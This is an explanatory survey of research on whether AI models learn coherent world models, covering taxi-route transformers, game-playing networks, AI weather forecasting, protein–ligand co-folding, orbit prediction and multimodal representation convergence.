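### What happens after a detour

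Vafa and colleagues' detour experiment avoids this difficulty because the model only has to reach its destination using legal turns. At each step, there was a fixed probability that they would replace the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
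|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with delays | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data have about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, a trip of that length has a 32 per cent chance of at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

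The random-walk model was much more robust, and the amount of training does not explain its advantage over the model trained with delays. The two had the same number of parameters, and the model trained with delays processed more data in total because it went through its training set five times. But that model was trained only on sensible routes, whereas random walks also include the wrong turns, loops and returns that follow a detour.

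Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not continue without one. The resulting map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map, rather than a good map that it occasionally made errors in following.

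### Othello, chess and seating puzzles

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's discs. Researchers trained transformers to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, and could decode the positions of the discs from the networks' internal activity. Balogh and Jelasity cite three groups who argue that this internal representation of the board helps determine the predicted moves, and one that found the networks' knowledge of the game to be fragmented.

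Vafa and colleagues tested two of these networks, and both made only legal moves when none of their moves were replaced. The network trained on championship games scored zero for compression, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when random legal moves replaced 10 per cent of its choices. The network trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98 for compression, and 97 per cent of its games stayed legal in the same test.

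In chess, random games have not had such a clear advantage. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on different kinds of game, then had opponents play legal moves against each one until it made an illegal move. Against random play, a transformer trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for one trained on 16 million human games. The training sets differ in size as well as kind, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference. All 24 transformers made illegal moves.

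The choice of opponent mattered as much as it did in Go. The network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games when its opponent chose the moves to which the network assigned the highest probability, and in 97 per cent when its opponent chose the moves most likely to provoke an error.

Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models logic puzzles about assigning three people to three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged the same new statement differently after each set, so its compression score was only 0.21. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

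### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the Manhattan model trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion from Vafa and colleagues. They argue that the model contains a faithful map but sometimes fails to track its position on that map.

Each of the network's 48 layers passes on 1,600 numbers. Beckmann and colleagues averaged these numbers over many visits to the same intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave each intersection its own pattern. They used the closest pattern to guess the taxi's position on new rides. At layer 18, the guess was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of the intersections.

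To test whether the model uses these patterns, they chose cases where the taxi was one move from its destination. They replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections.

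Streets were harder to recover. Beckmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the eight directions to predict which intersection the taxi would reach if it went that way. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal moves from intersections left out of their training. In another test, the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the model a direction and checked which other pattern grew most. That pattern represented the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets. Both results are far better than chance, but some of the errors could be in the map as well as in the probes.

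They also found a signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns, but the share of distant destinations it reached fell from 94 to 23 per cent. The model therefore relies on partly separate mechanisms to make legal turns and to reach a destination.

### How the model loses its place

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the strange map from routes that were unusual for this model. They had chosen origins and destinations at random from the whole map, so the two were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model reached 81 per cent of these destinations but made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of the rides.

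Most of the illegal moves came late in long rides. In 57 per cent of the rides that ended in an illegal move, the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up only 5.4 per cent of all states in the test and 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary training routes.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute these failures to overlap between the patterns for different intersections. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space that has effectively a few hundred dimensions. The overlap does little harm when the signal for the taxi's true position is strong. But that signal weakens late in a long ride, and the pattern for another intersection can then become stronger and lead the model to propose a turn that does not exist at the real one. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have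 similar patterns, and the model can often recover its position from its recent history.

In the hardest detour test, the researchers replaced three quarters of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Over 10,000 rides, the model made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent, reached its destination on 63.6 per cent and stopped somewhere else on the rest. The replacement turns mostly led away from the destination. They did not cause errors immediately, but they produced the long, improbable rides on which the position signal fades.

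The compression test seems to have failed for the same reason. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the model's internal activity showed the correct intersection at the end of both routes, so the failures must have begun later, during the continuations. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away.

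If the explanation is right, giving the model its correct location should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the pattern for the correct intersection after every move, which raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. But success in the hardest detour test rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. The model's losing track of its location is clearly part of the problem, but most of the detour failures remained after this correction.

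### What the reply leaves standing

Beckmann and colleagues' main analysis covers only the random-walk model. Their appendices also cover the model that found 97 per cent of shortest routes, and its results were much worse. The averaged patterns identified only 12.7 per cent of intersections reliably, and the street probes were right for 23.5 per cent of legal moves. In the hardest detour test, the model never reached its destination.

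Some of this is due to how the researchers read the network. A trained probe identified the shortest-route model's position 92 per cent of the time on new rides, compared with 54 per cent for the averaged patterns. But when the researchers edited the position using the directions the probe had found, the model chose the matching move in only about a fifth of cases. Although it contains a working goal compass, this model is therefore the better example of strong performance without an accurate map, and the reply supports that reading.

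The disagreement over the random-walk model is partly about what counts as its world model. If the world model is just the stored map, it is good. If it is whatever lets the system predict what will happen next, it includes the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position, and it becomes unreliable on long rides. Vafa and colleagues' tests correctly detected that unreliability, but they could not show which part of the system caused it, because a wrong map and a lost position can produce the same illegal turn.

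Evidence from inside a model can separate these explanations, but decoding alone is not enough. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the trained network's patterns (R² of 0.99), but even an untrained network of the same design gave an R² of about 0.5. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess networks, the decoded board had no causal role in predicting the next move. The position edits are the strongest part of the reply because they show that the Manhattan model uses the decoded information.

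The explanation matters to an engineer who wants to fix the system, though it makes no difference to a passenger whose taxi is sent down a street that doesn't exist. The random-walk model seems to need more training on long rides to distant places. A smaller network trained on six passes through the random walks instead of one had a map of similar quality, but it avoided illegal moves on 96.7 per cent of rides and succeeded in 77.5 per cent of the hardest detour tests.

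The shortest-route model needs a better map or a way to avoid unfamiliar situations. After every missed turn, a navigation device could give it the taxi's current position as a new origin. The model's input would then be a new trip without the detour, which it handles well. This would work best for common taxi trips. When origins and destinations were chosen at random from across the map, about a quarter of the model's routes were invalid even without a detour.

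## Can AI predict weather and molecules better than earlier methods without learning the physics?

Nobody can predict unaided the temperature across the whole Earth in three days, or the position of every atom in a protein, so AI systems in these fields are usually compared with physics-based programs that experts have improved for decades. Such a program predicts much better than a person, but it is still an approximation, so an AI system can outperform it with a model that also has errors. Most AI weather forecasters still rely on physics-based programs, which help produce the records they train on and estimate the conditions from which each forecast starts.

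### How a learned forecaster works

A physics-based program divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air moves between them. ICON, a program from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, advances its forecast in steps of 4.5 seconds when its cells are 2.5 kilometres wide, so a ten-day forecast needs 192,000 steps. When the cells are larger, programs use simplified formulas for processes that the grid cannot represent, such as thunderstorms.

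A learned forecaster replaces the equations with a neural network, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*:

x(t + Δt) = NN_θ(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, given as wind, temperature and other variables at each point on a global grid. The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours, and θ are the network's adjustable parameters. The training data are about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. Training compares the network's prediction with the next recorded state and adjusts θ to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes only 40 six-hour steps.

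The first successful AI weather models were deterministic, producing one forecast for each starting state. Newer probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread indicates uncertainty. GenCast turns random noise into possible future states, while FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, makes small random changes inside four separately trained networks.

### Ordinary weather and storm tracks

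Forecasters often score an ensemble by its continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble, and y is what happened. A lower score is better. The first term is the average error. The second lowers the score when the forecasts are more spread out, so that an ensemble gains nothing by understating the uncertainty. For a single forecast, the score is the size of the error.

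*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on forecasts of 2022 temperatures over land, made 12 to 120 hours ahead. At every lead time, both AI models had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of probabilistic forecasts. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's score was 25 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17 per cent better.

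Weather services, however, usually correct a raw ensemble with statistics on its past errors. A simple correction of this kind improved the physics-based forecasts by 14 per cent at 72 hours. WeatherNext 2 is still about 13 per cent better than the corrected forecasts, but the correction removed more than half of its advantage over the raw ones.

The AI models also predict tropical cyclone tracks well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability each ensemble gave to the actual positions of 41 storms in 2025. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the storms, and GenCast did better than ECMWF's for 78 per cent. Unusual paths may be harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier deterministic model, predicted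 the tracks of the 2020–2024 storms better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Record heat, cold and wind

A model that has only learned patterns might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever the weather in 2020 was more extreme than any ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid point and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring points during the same event.

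In one comparison, three deterministic AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) mostly had smaller errors in ordinary conditions than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly all lead times, and the gap was widest for short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, with errors that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

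Wessel and colleagues object that the two kinds of forecast have different targets. Suppose a town's record is 38 degrees, and today's conditions give a 20 per cent chance of 40 degrees in three days and an 80 per cent chance of 34. A deterministic model that minimises squared error will forecast the average, 35.2 degrees, so it will miss every such record even if it has learned the odds perfectly. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it can forecast 40 degrees.

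This explains why deterministic AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't explain why their errors were larger. If X is a run drawn at random from the possible outcomes and μ is their average, the expected squared error for an observed temperature y is:

E(X − y)² = (μ − y)² + Var(X)

The average therefore beats a random run even when a record occurs. On a day when the town reaches 40 degrees, the forecast of 35.2 is off by 4.8 degrees, while random runs have a root mean square error of 5.4. Either HRES had information that the AI models failed to use, or it tended to forecast extremes. Averaging should also matter least in short-range forecasts, where there is little uncertainty, yet the AI models did worst relative to HRES in those forecasts.

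Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem. The table shows how well Wessel and colleagues' four ensembles predicted heat records in 2022. The Brier score, also used in the parole example, is the squared error of a forecast probability.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score at 72 hours (%) | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45 |
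| ECMWF, corrected | 14 | 9–16 |
| GenCast | 21 | 11–21 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24 | 9–17 |

The AI models' probabilities were also more reliable. Records occurred 48 per cent more often than the raw physics-based ensemble implied at 72 hours, and 28 per cent less often than the corrected ensemble implied. For WeatherNext 2, the difference was about 3 per cent.

The result depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The table uses the operational estimate, on which both AI models had received extra training. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, though not at 84. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext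 2 was better than the physics-based ensemble by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in either AI ensemble, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based one.

The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too, according to Physics World. The newer evidence favours the AI models, at least for heat.

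Predicting a local record is also a fairly easy test of extrapolation. Forty degrees may be unprecedented in London but not in Madrid, and a global model trains on data from both cities. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models can learn from similar events in other regions, and Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast did well at predicting Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

### Storms stronger than the training data

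AI models struggle most with events that have no close precedent anywhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one by some of the same researchers, in which AI models could not forecast tropical cyclones of unprecedented strength. In Chalumeau and colleagues' tests on the 2025 storms, the newer models FGN and GenCast located the strongest winds and lowest pressures better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at nearly all lead times. But both tended to underestimate the peak winds, while the ECMWF ensemble's average error stayed below 10 per cent.

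The training data are probably part of the cause. ERA5 underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones, and the AI models' storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after extra training on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds. But the models did learn how wind and pressure are related. Once Chalumeau and colleagues removed the differences in overall strength, the relationship matched the one in the operational data. FGN's training never scored wind and pressure jointly, so FGN must have learned this physical relationship indirectly.

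One proposed remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show how one might make them. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would send it towards the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which indicates a stronger storm. Such examples help only if the model that produces them simulates extreme storms accurately.

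### The missing butterfly effect

In a physics-based simulation, a tiny disturbance grows very fast in regions with thunderstorms. It changes the whole cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours and affects even the largest weather systems after about two weeks. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements.

Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models for the butterfly effect in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They ran each model from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty and compared the results with ICON's. In some models the differences grew slowly, as if better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. In others, numerical noise made them grow quickly, and for some models this noise depended on the type of computer chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic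 Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that in four more recent probabilistic models, errors spread to larger scales as they should, but tiny errors still grow too slowly at first.

This hardly affects today's forecasts, because their starting conditions contain much larger errors. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main source of error only if uncertainty in the starting conditions fell to about a tenth of its current level.

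The absence of the butterfly effect may even help a network's predictions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables at long intervals predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given all the variables at short intervals behaved much more like the true system, but their errors in the slow variables were about seven times as large. The researchers argue that networks given only the slow variables learn the average influence of the fast ones without inheriting the errors that the fast ones amplify.

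They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the one-hour network, small disturbances grew much more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from running the one-hour network 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. Still, a forecasting model can evidently predict large weather patterns more accurately by leaving out some of the atmosphere's real physics.

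### Does AlphaFold 3 know why molecules bind?

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular place on a protein, called the binding site. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a smaller molecule, called the ligand. It predicts the position of every atom in both and gives confidence scores for the prediction. Researchers call this co-folding because the program predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's place in it together. They usually count a prediction as correct if the root mean square distance between the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's atoms is no more than 2 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.

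By this measure, AlphaFold 3 is far ahead of earlier methods. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report that on a standard test it places about 81 per cent of ligands correctly, against 38 per cent for DiffDock, an earlier AI program. When researchers specify the binding site, AlphaFold 3 gets more than 93 per cent right and AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program, about 60 per cent. But *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes a persistent concern that test cases may have leaked into the training data.

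Masters and colleagues tested whether such programs respond to the forces that hold a ligand in place. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They made three versions of the protein, each with every amino acid in the binding site replaced. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attraction to ATP. The second used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should fill the space and push ATP out. The third replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

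AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all put ATP in the right site on normal CDK2. After the change to glycine, all four programs left it there in much the same position. After the change to phenylalanine, some moved it, but two kept it entirely inside the site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The programs' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on a protein and inhibitor that were not in it. Three of the four programs again gave almost the same answer each time.

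They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. After each type of change to the protein, the model left the ligand in the same place in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. Its confidence scores were little help in identifying these cases. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, it placed 78 per cent of ligands correctly on the normal proteins and still put 42 to 52 per cent in the same place on the altered ones.

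These tests don't show that the programs ignore chemistry. When Masters and colleagues altered a sugar step by step so that it could no longer form its usual bonds with a protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the protein's binding pocket, and Chai-1 did so at the first step. The altered binding sites are also very unlike natural proteins, and the expected answers come from chemical principles. But the changes to the sites were so drastic that a program relying on the forces between atoms should have responded to them.

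A later comparison, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, provides similar evidence without using artificial proteins. It finds that the accuracy of current co-folding programs depends strongly on how closely a case resembles their training data. When they fail on an unfamiliar case, they either never generate the correct position or rank another one above it.

### Planets without gravity

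Neither the atmosphere nor a protein has a short formula with which to compare what a network has learned. Planetary orbits do. Johannes Kepler could predict them very precisely from geometric rules before Isaac Newton explained them by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and three colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

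The researchers then trained the network further on 100 small datasets to test how it adapted to new tasks. In each dataset, the correct answer was a weighted sum of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that make up the state. After this training, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

In another test, they trained it to output the force on each planet, then used a formula-searching program to find the law behind its answers. The search found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

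The original task arguably didn't require a force law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet repeats a fixed ellipse, which a network can continue without knowing anything about force. Most of gravity's effect is also hard to detect in the weekly data, because the researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, spaced about 0.014 of the Earth's distance from the sun apart. A straight line through the Earth's last two weekly positions would miss the next one by about one of these intervals, and the miss for Jupiter would be about a thirtieth of that. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the network knows the force.

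The comparison with the other model is also not quite fair. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a star, so it is hard to work out a planet's own mass from its positions, and the force depends on that mass. But a network that had learned the rest of Newton's law could still have found that the force falls with the square of the distance, and this one didn't.

A network might also store the shape of each ellipse instead of masses and velocities. It would then do badly on tasks built from Newton's quantities despite having a coherent description of the orbits. The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a usable law of force, but it doesn't show that networks can't learn one. The paper cites 2023 work in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into it.

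Vafa and his colleagues suggest that the network may learn only as much of the state as its training task requires. When they trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the networks' boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

### Which uses can tolerate the gap

AI can predict routine weather better than earlier methods without learning the physics. Forecasters start each forecast from fresh observations, so errors don't build up from week to week, and they can compare every forecast with what happened. Most users also care about the large weather patterns that AI models predict well, rather than how a tiny disturbance would spread.

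A search for new drugs can also succeed when some predicted details are wrong, because chemists test the most promising candidates in the laboratory. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches that used protein shapes from AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3. Ligand positions based on those shapes had seemed less accurate than positions based on measured shapes. But researchers found about as many new ligands with the AlphaFold 2 shapes as with the measured ones, and the ligands were of similar quality.

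It is much riskier to use a co-folding program to judge whether a mutation will stop a drug from working. The mutation's effect depends on how the altered binding site attracts or repels the drug, but Masters and colleagues found that the programs often make the same prediction as for the unaltered protein. A researcher who trusted a high confidence score and skipped the laboratory test could easily miss that the drug no longer binds.

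The evidence on extreme weather warnings is mixed. In a press release about Zhang's study, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quotes co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The later results on heat weaken that claim for temperature, but a city deciding whether to evacuate before a cyclone still has good reason to consult a physics-based forecast of the peak winds, because it must act before it can know which model was right.

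Errors are even harder to correct in long climate simulations, which run for decades without new observations and often concern conditions absent from the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing physics probably matters most in these simulations. An orbit predictor would have a similar problem if someone used it to steer a spacecraft. Firing the engine takes the craft off its ellipse, and the new path depends on the forces that the network never had to learn.

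## What do images, video and sound add to what text teaches about the world?

The network that predicted planetary orbits received only positions, and it did not learn the law of force from them. A language model trained on text alone may have similar gaps, because it learns about objects, places and sounds only from what people have written about them. Multimodal models also train on images, video or sound. The extra data can average out random errors, show things that people seldom write down, and resolve ambiguities.

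### Noise, gaps and ambiguities

Suppose the hospital robot measures its distance from a bed with a camera and with an echo sounder. Each measurement has random errors with a standard deviation σ of 2 centimetres, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the robot averages the measurements, the standard deviation of the result is:

σ_average = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

This is 1.41 centimetres if the errors are independent and 1.73 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Each additional instrument with that correlation would reduce the figure by less than the one before, and it would never fall below 1.41.

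Averaging does not remove an error that both instruments share. If an engineer calibrated both with a tape measure that reads 5 centimetres too high, both distances will be 5 centimetres too long, and so will any weighted average of them. Text and photographs from the internet can share errors in the same way, because people choose what to record. Hardly anyone photographs or writes about an empty corridor, so a model trained on both text and photographs may still overestimate how often corridors are blocked.

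Adding a poor second source can also make an estimate worse. If the echo sounder's errors have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, a plain average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 3.16 centimetres, which is worse than the camera alone. Giving the camera nine times as much weight reduces that to 1.90 centimetres. A system therefore has to learn how much to rely on each kind of data.

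Text also leaves out a great deal. People seldom write down the exact shape of a door handle, the time between a push and a fall, or the tone in which someone said "fine", though in principle they could, since an image file is only a long list of numbers.

Finally, one kind of data can resolve an ambiguity in another. In a camera image, a box 1 metre high and 10 metres away looks as tall as a box 2 metres high and 20 metres away, so a delivery note that gives the box's height also makes it possible to work out its distance. A picture can also clarify text, for example by showing whose left is meant in "the bed is to the left of the door".

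### What text alone conveys

Text contains more about perception than one might expect. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that when language models were trained on text, their internal representations of colour words partly matched how similar the colours look to people.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used what a language model had learned from text to change what other models recognize in images. For each word, they computed a vector, the change to a network's internal activity that most increases its tendency to output that word. They then fitted a single rotation from one model's vectors to another's on some words and tested it on others.

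In one experiment, researchers took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a language model, rotated it, and added it to the part of a vision–language model that processes images. The input was two photographs of dogs side by side, and they added the vector to only one half. With vectors from four language models, three of them trained only on text, the vision–language model reported the new object in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests. Without the added vector, it did so in 0.05 per cent.

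The vision–language model had trained on images paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on 19 image classifiers that had never processed text and only sorted pictures into 1,000 numbered categories. For categories left out of the fitting, a vector from a language model raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold relative to the others. On a logarithmic scale, this was 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own vector. Vectors from the classifiers also worked in language models, where they had 20 per cent of the full effect.

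About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so the language models' vectors indicated the general kind of object better than the exact category. The classifiers were not trained on text, but people had chosen their categories, which gave them some of the structure of language. Vision models trained without category labels did not match the language models in this test, but Murphy and Brostow note that these vision models' internal activity resembles that of language models.

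### Do models trained on different data converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they use. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it were fully true, it would matter little in the long run whether a model learned from text or from images.

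To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each picture, one finds the k other pictures whose representations are most similar to it, then finds the k nearest captions to its caption, and counts how many items appear in both lists:

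score = number of shared neighbours / k

The average score over all the pictures is 1 if the two models always agree, and would be about 0.01 by chance with k = 10. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 pictures are too few. If the collection contains only a handful of cars, a vision model and a language model will both pick those cars as neighbours because there is nothing closer. In a large collection, the two models may reasonably pick different neighbours, with the vision model choosing a car photographed from the same angle and the language model choosing a caption about the same make of car.

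For one vision model and one language model, the score was 0.135 with 1,024 pictures, meaning they shared between one and two of their ten neighbours. It fell to 0.008 with 15 million pictures. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection does not by itself eliminate agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the score for text and images hardly changed as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore agree on which things are broadly alike, but not on which are most alike.

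Short captions might explain some of the low agreement between language and vision models, since a language model can't match pictures by the angle of a car if the captions omit it. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. When the researchers ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity, agreement between language and vision models was still only 51 to 58 per cent of the level between vision models. Recent language models with better scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer agreed more with vision models, though the trend partly continued for two older measures of language ability.

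Part of the original evidence may also be an artefact of how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common measures give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and that these scores rise as networks get wider. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more comparisons produce a higher best score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but text and image representations still agreed on which items are neighbours.

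You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this comparison mixes up whether one looks at near or distant items with whether one compares relationships or exact distances. They found that models increasingly agreed on which items are related, both among neighbours and across the whole collection, but agreed much less on distances. The same pattern appeared when they compared video with text.

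The most sceptical result covers only language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models were more similar to one another than trained ones, with scores of 0.864 and 0.612, where 1 is a perfect match. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data rather than a common model of reality. Murphy and Brostow found the reverse for their vectors, where language models scored 0.78 after training and 0.57 when they replaced the trained layers with random ones. The two studies measured different things, so both results may be right.

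Overall, the tests support a weaker hypothesis than the original, which is that models trained on text and models trained on images come to represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. Even a perfect match would not show that either model is accurate, because both could share the same error. The remaining differences also mean that a language model could still learn something new from images.

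### Training with and without images

The most direct way to find out what images add is to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained models on 250 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave some up to 75 billion more tokens of images with accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same. The models trained on images did better on puzzles about mazes and maps described entirely in words, and their lead was wider among larger models.

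However, the researchers estimated from their fitted curves that a model trained on the mixtures would need 5 to 17 per cent more computing than a text-only model to predict ordinary text equally well. The comparison also does not show whether the pictures or the words that came with them improved the puzzle scores.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, including all the captions. One model in each pair received the real images, while the other received a blank placeholder for every piece of an image. The pairs came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those a network uses for each token).

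The models predicted ordinary text almost equally well with or without images, and the gap was never more than about 0.13 per cent. Their average scores on 15 general language tests were also close. Images did help the models predict the text that accompanied them, and this advantage grew as the researchers used more computing power.

The researchers then gave both models spatial problems written entirely in words.

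| Problems | Blank placeholders (% correct) | Real images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All spatial problems, smallest model | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| All spatial problems, largest model | 39.9 | 44.3 |
| Planning how to rearrange blocks, largest model | 21.0 | 27.6 |
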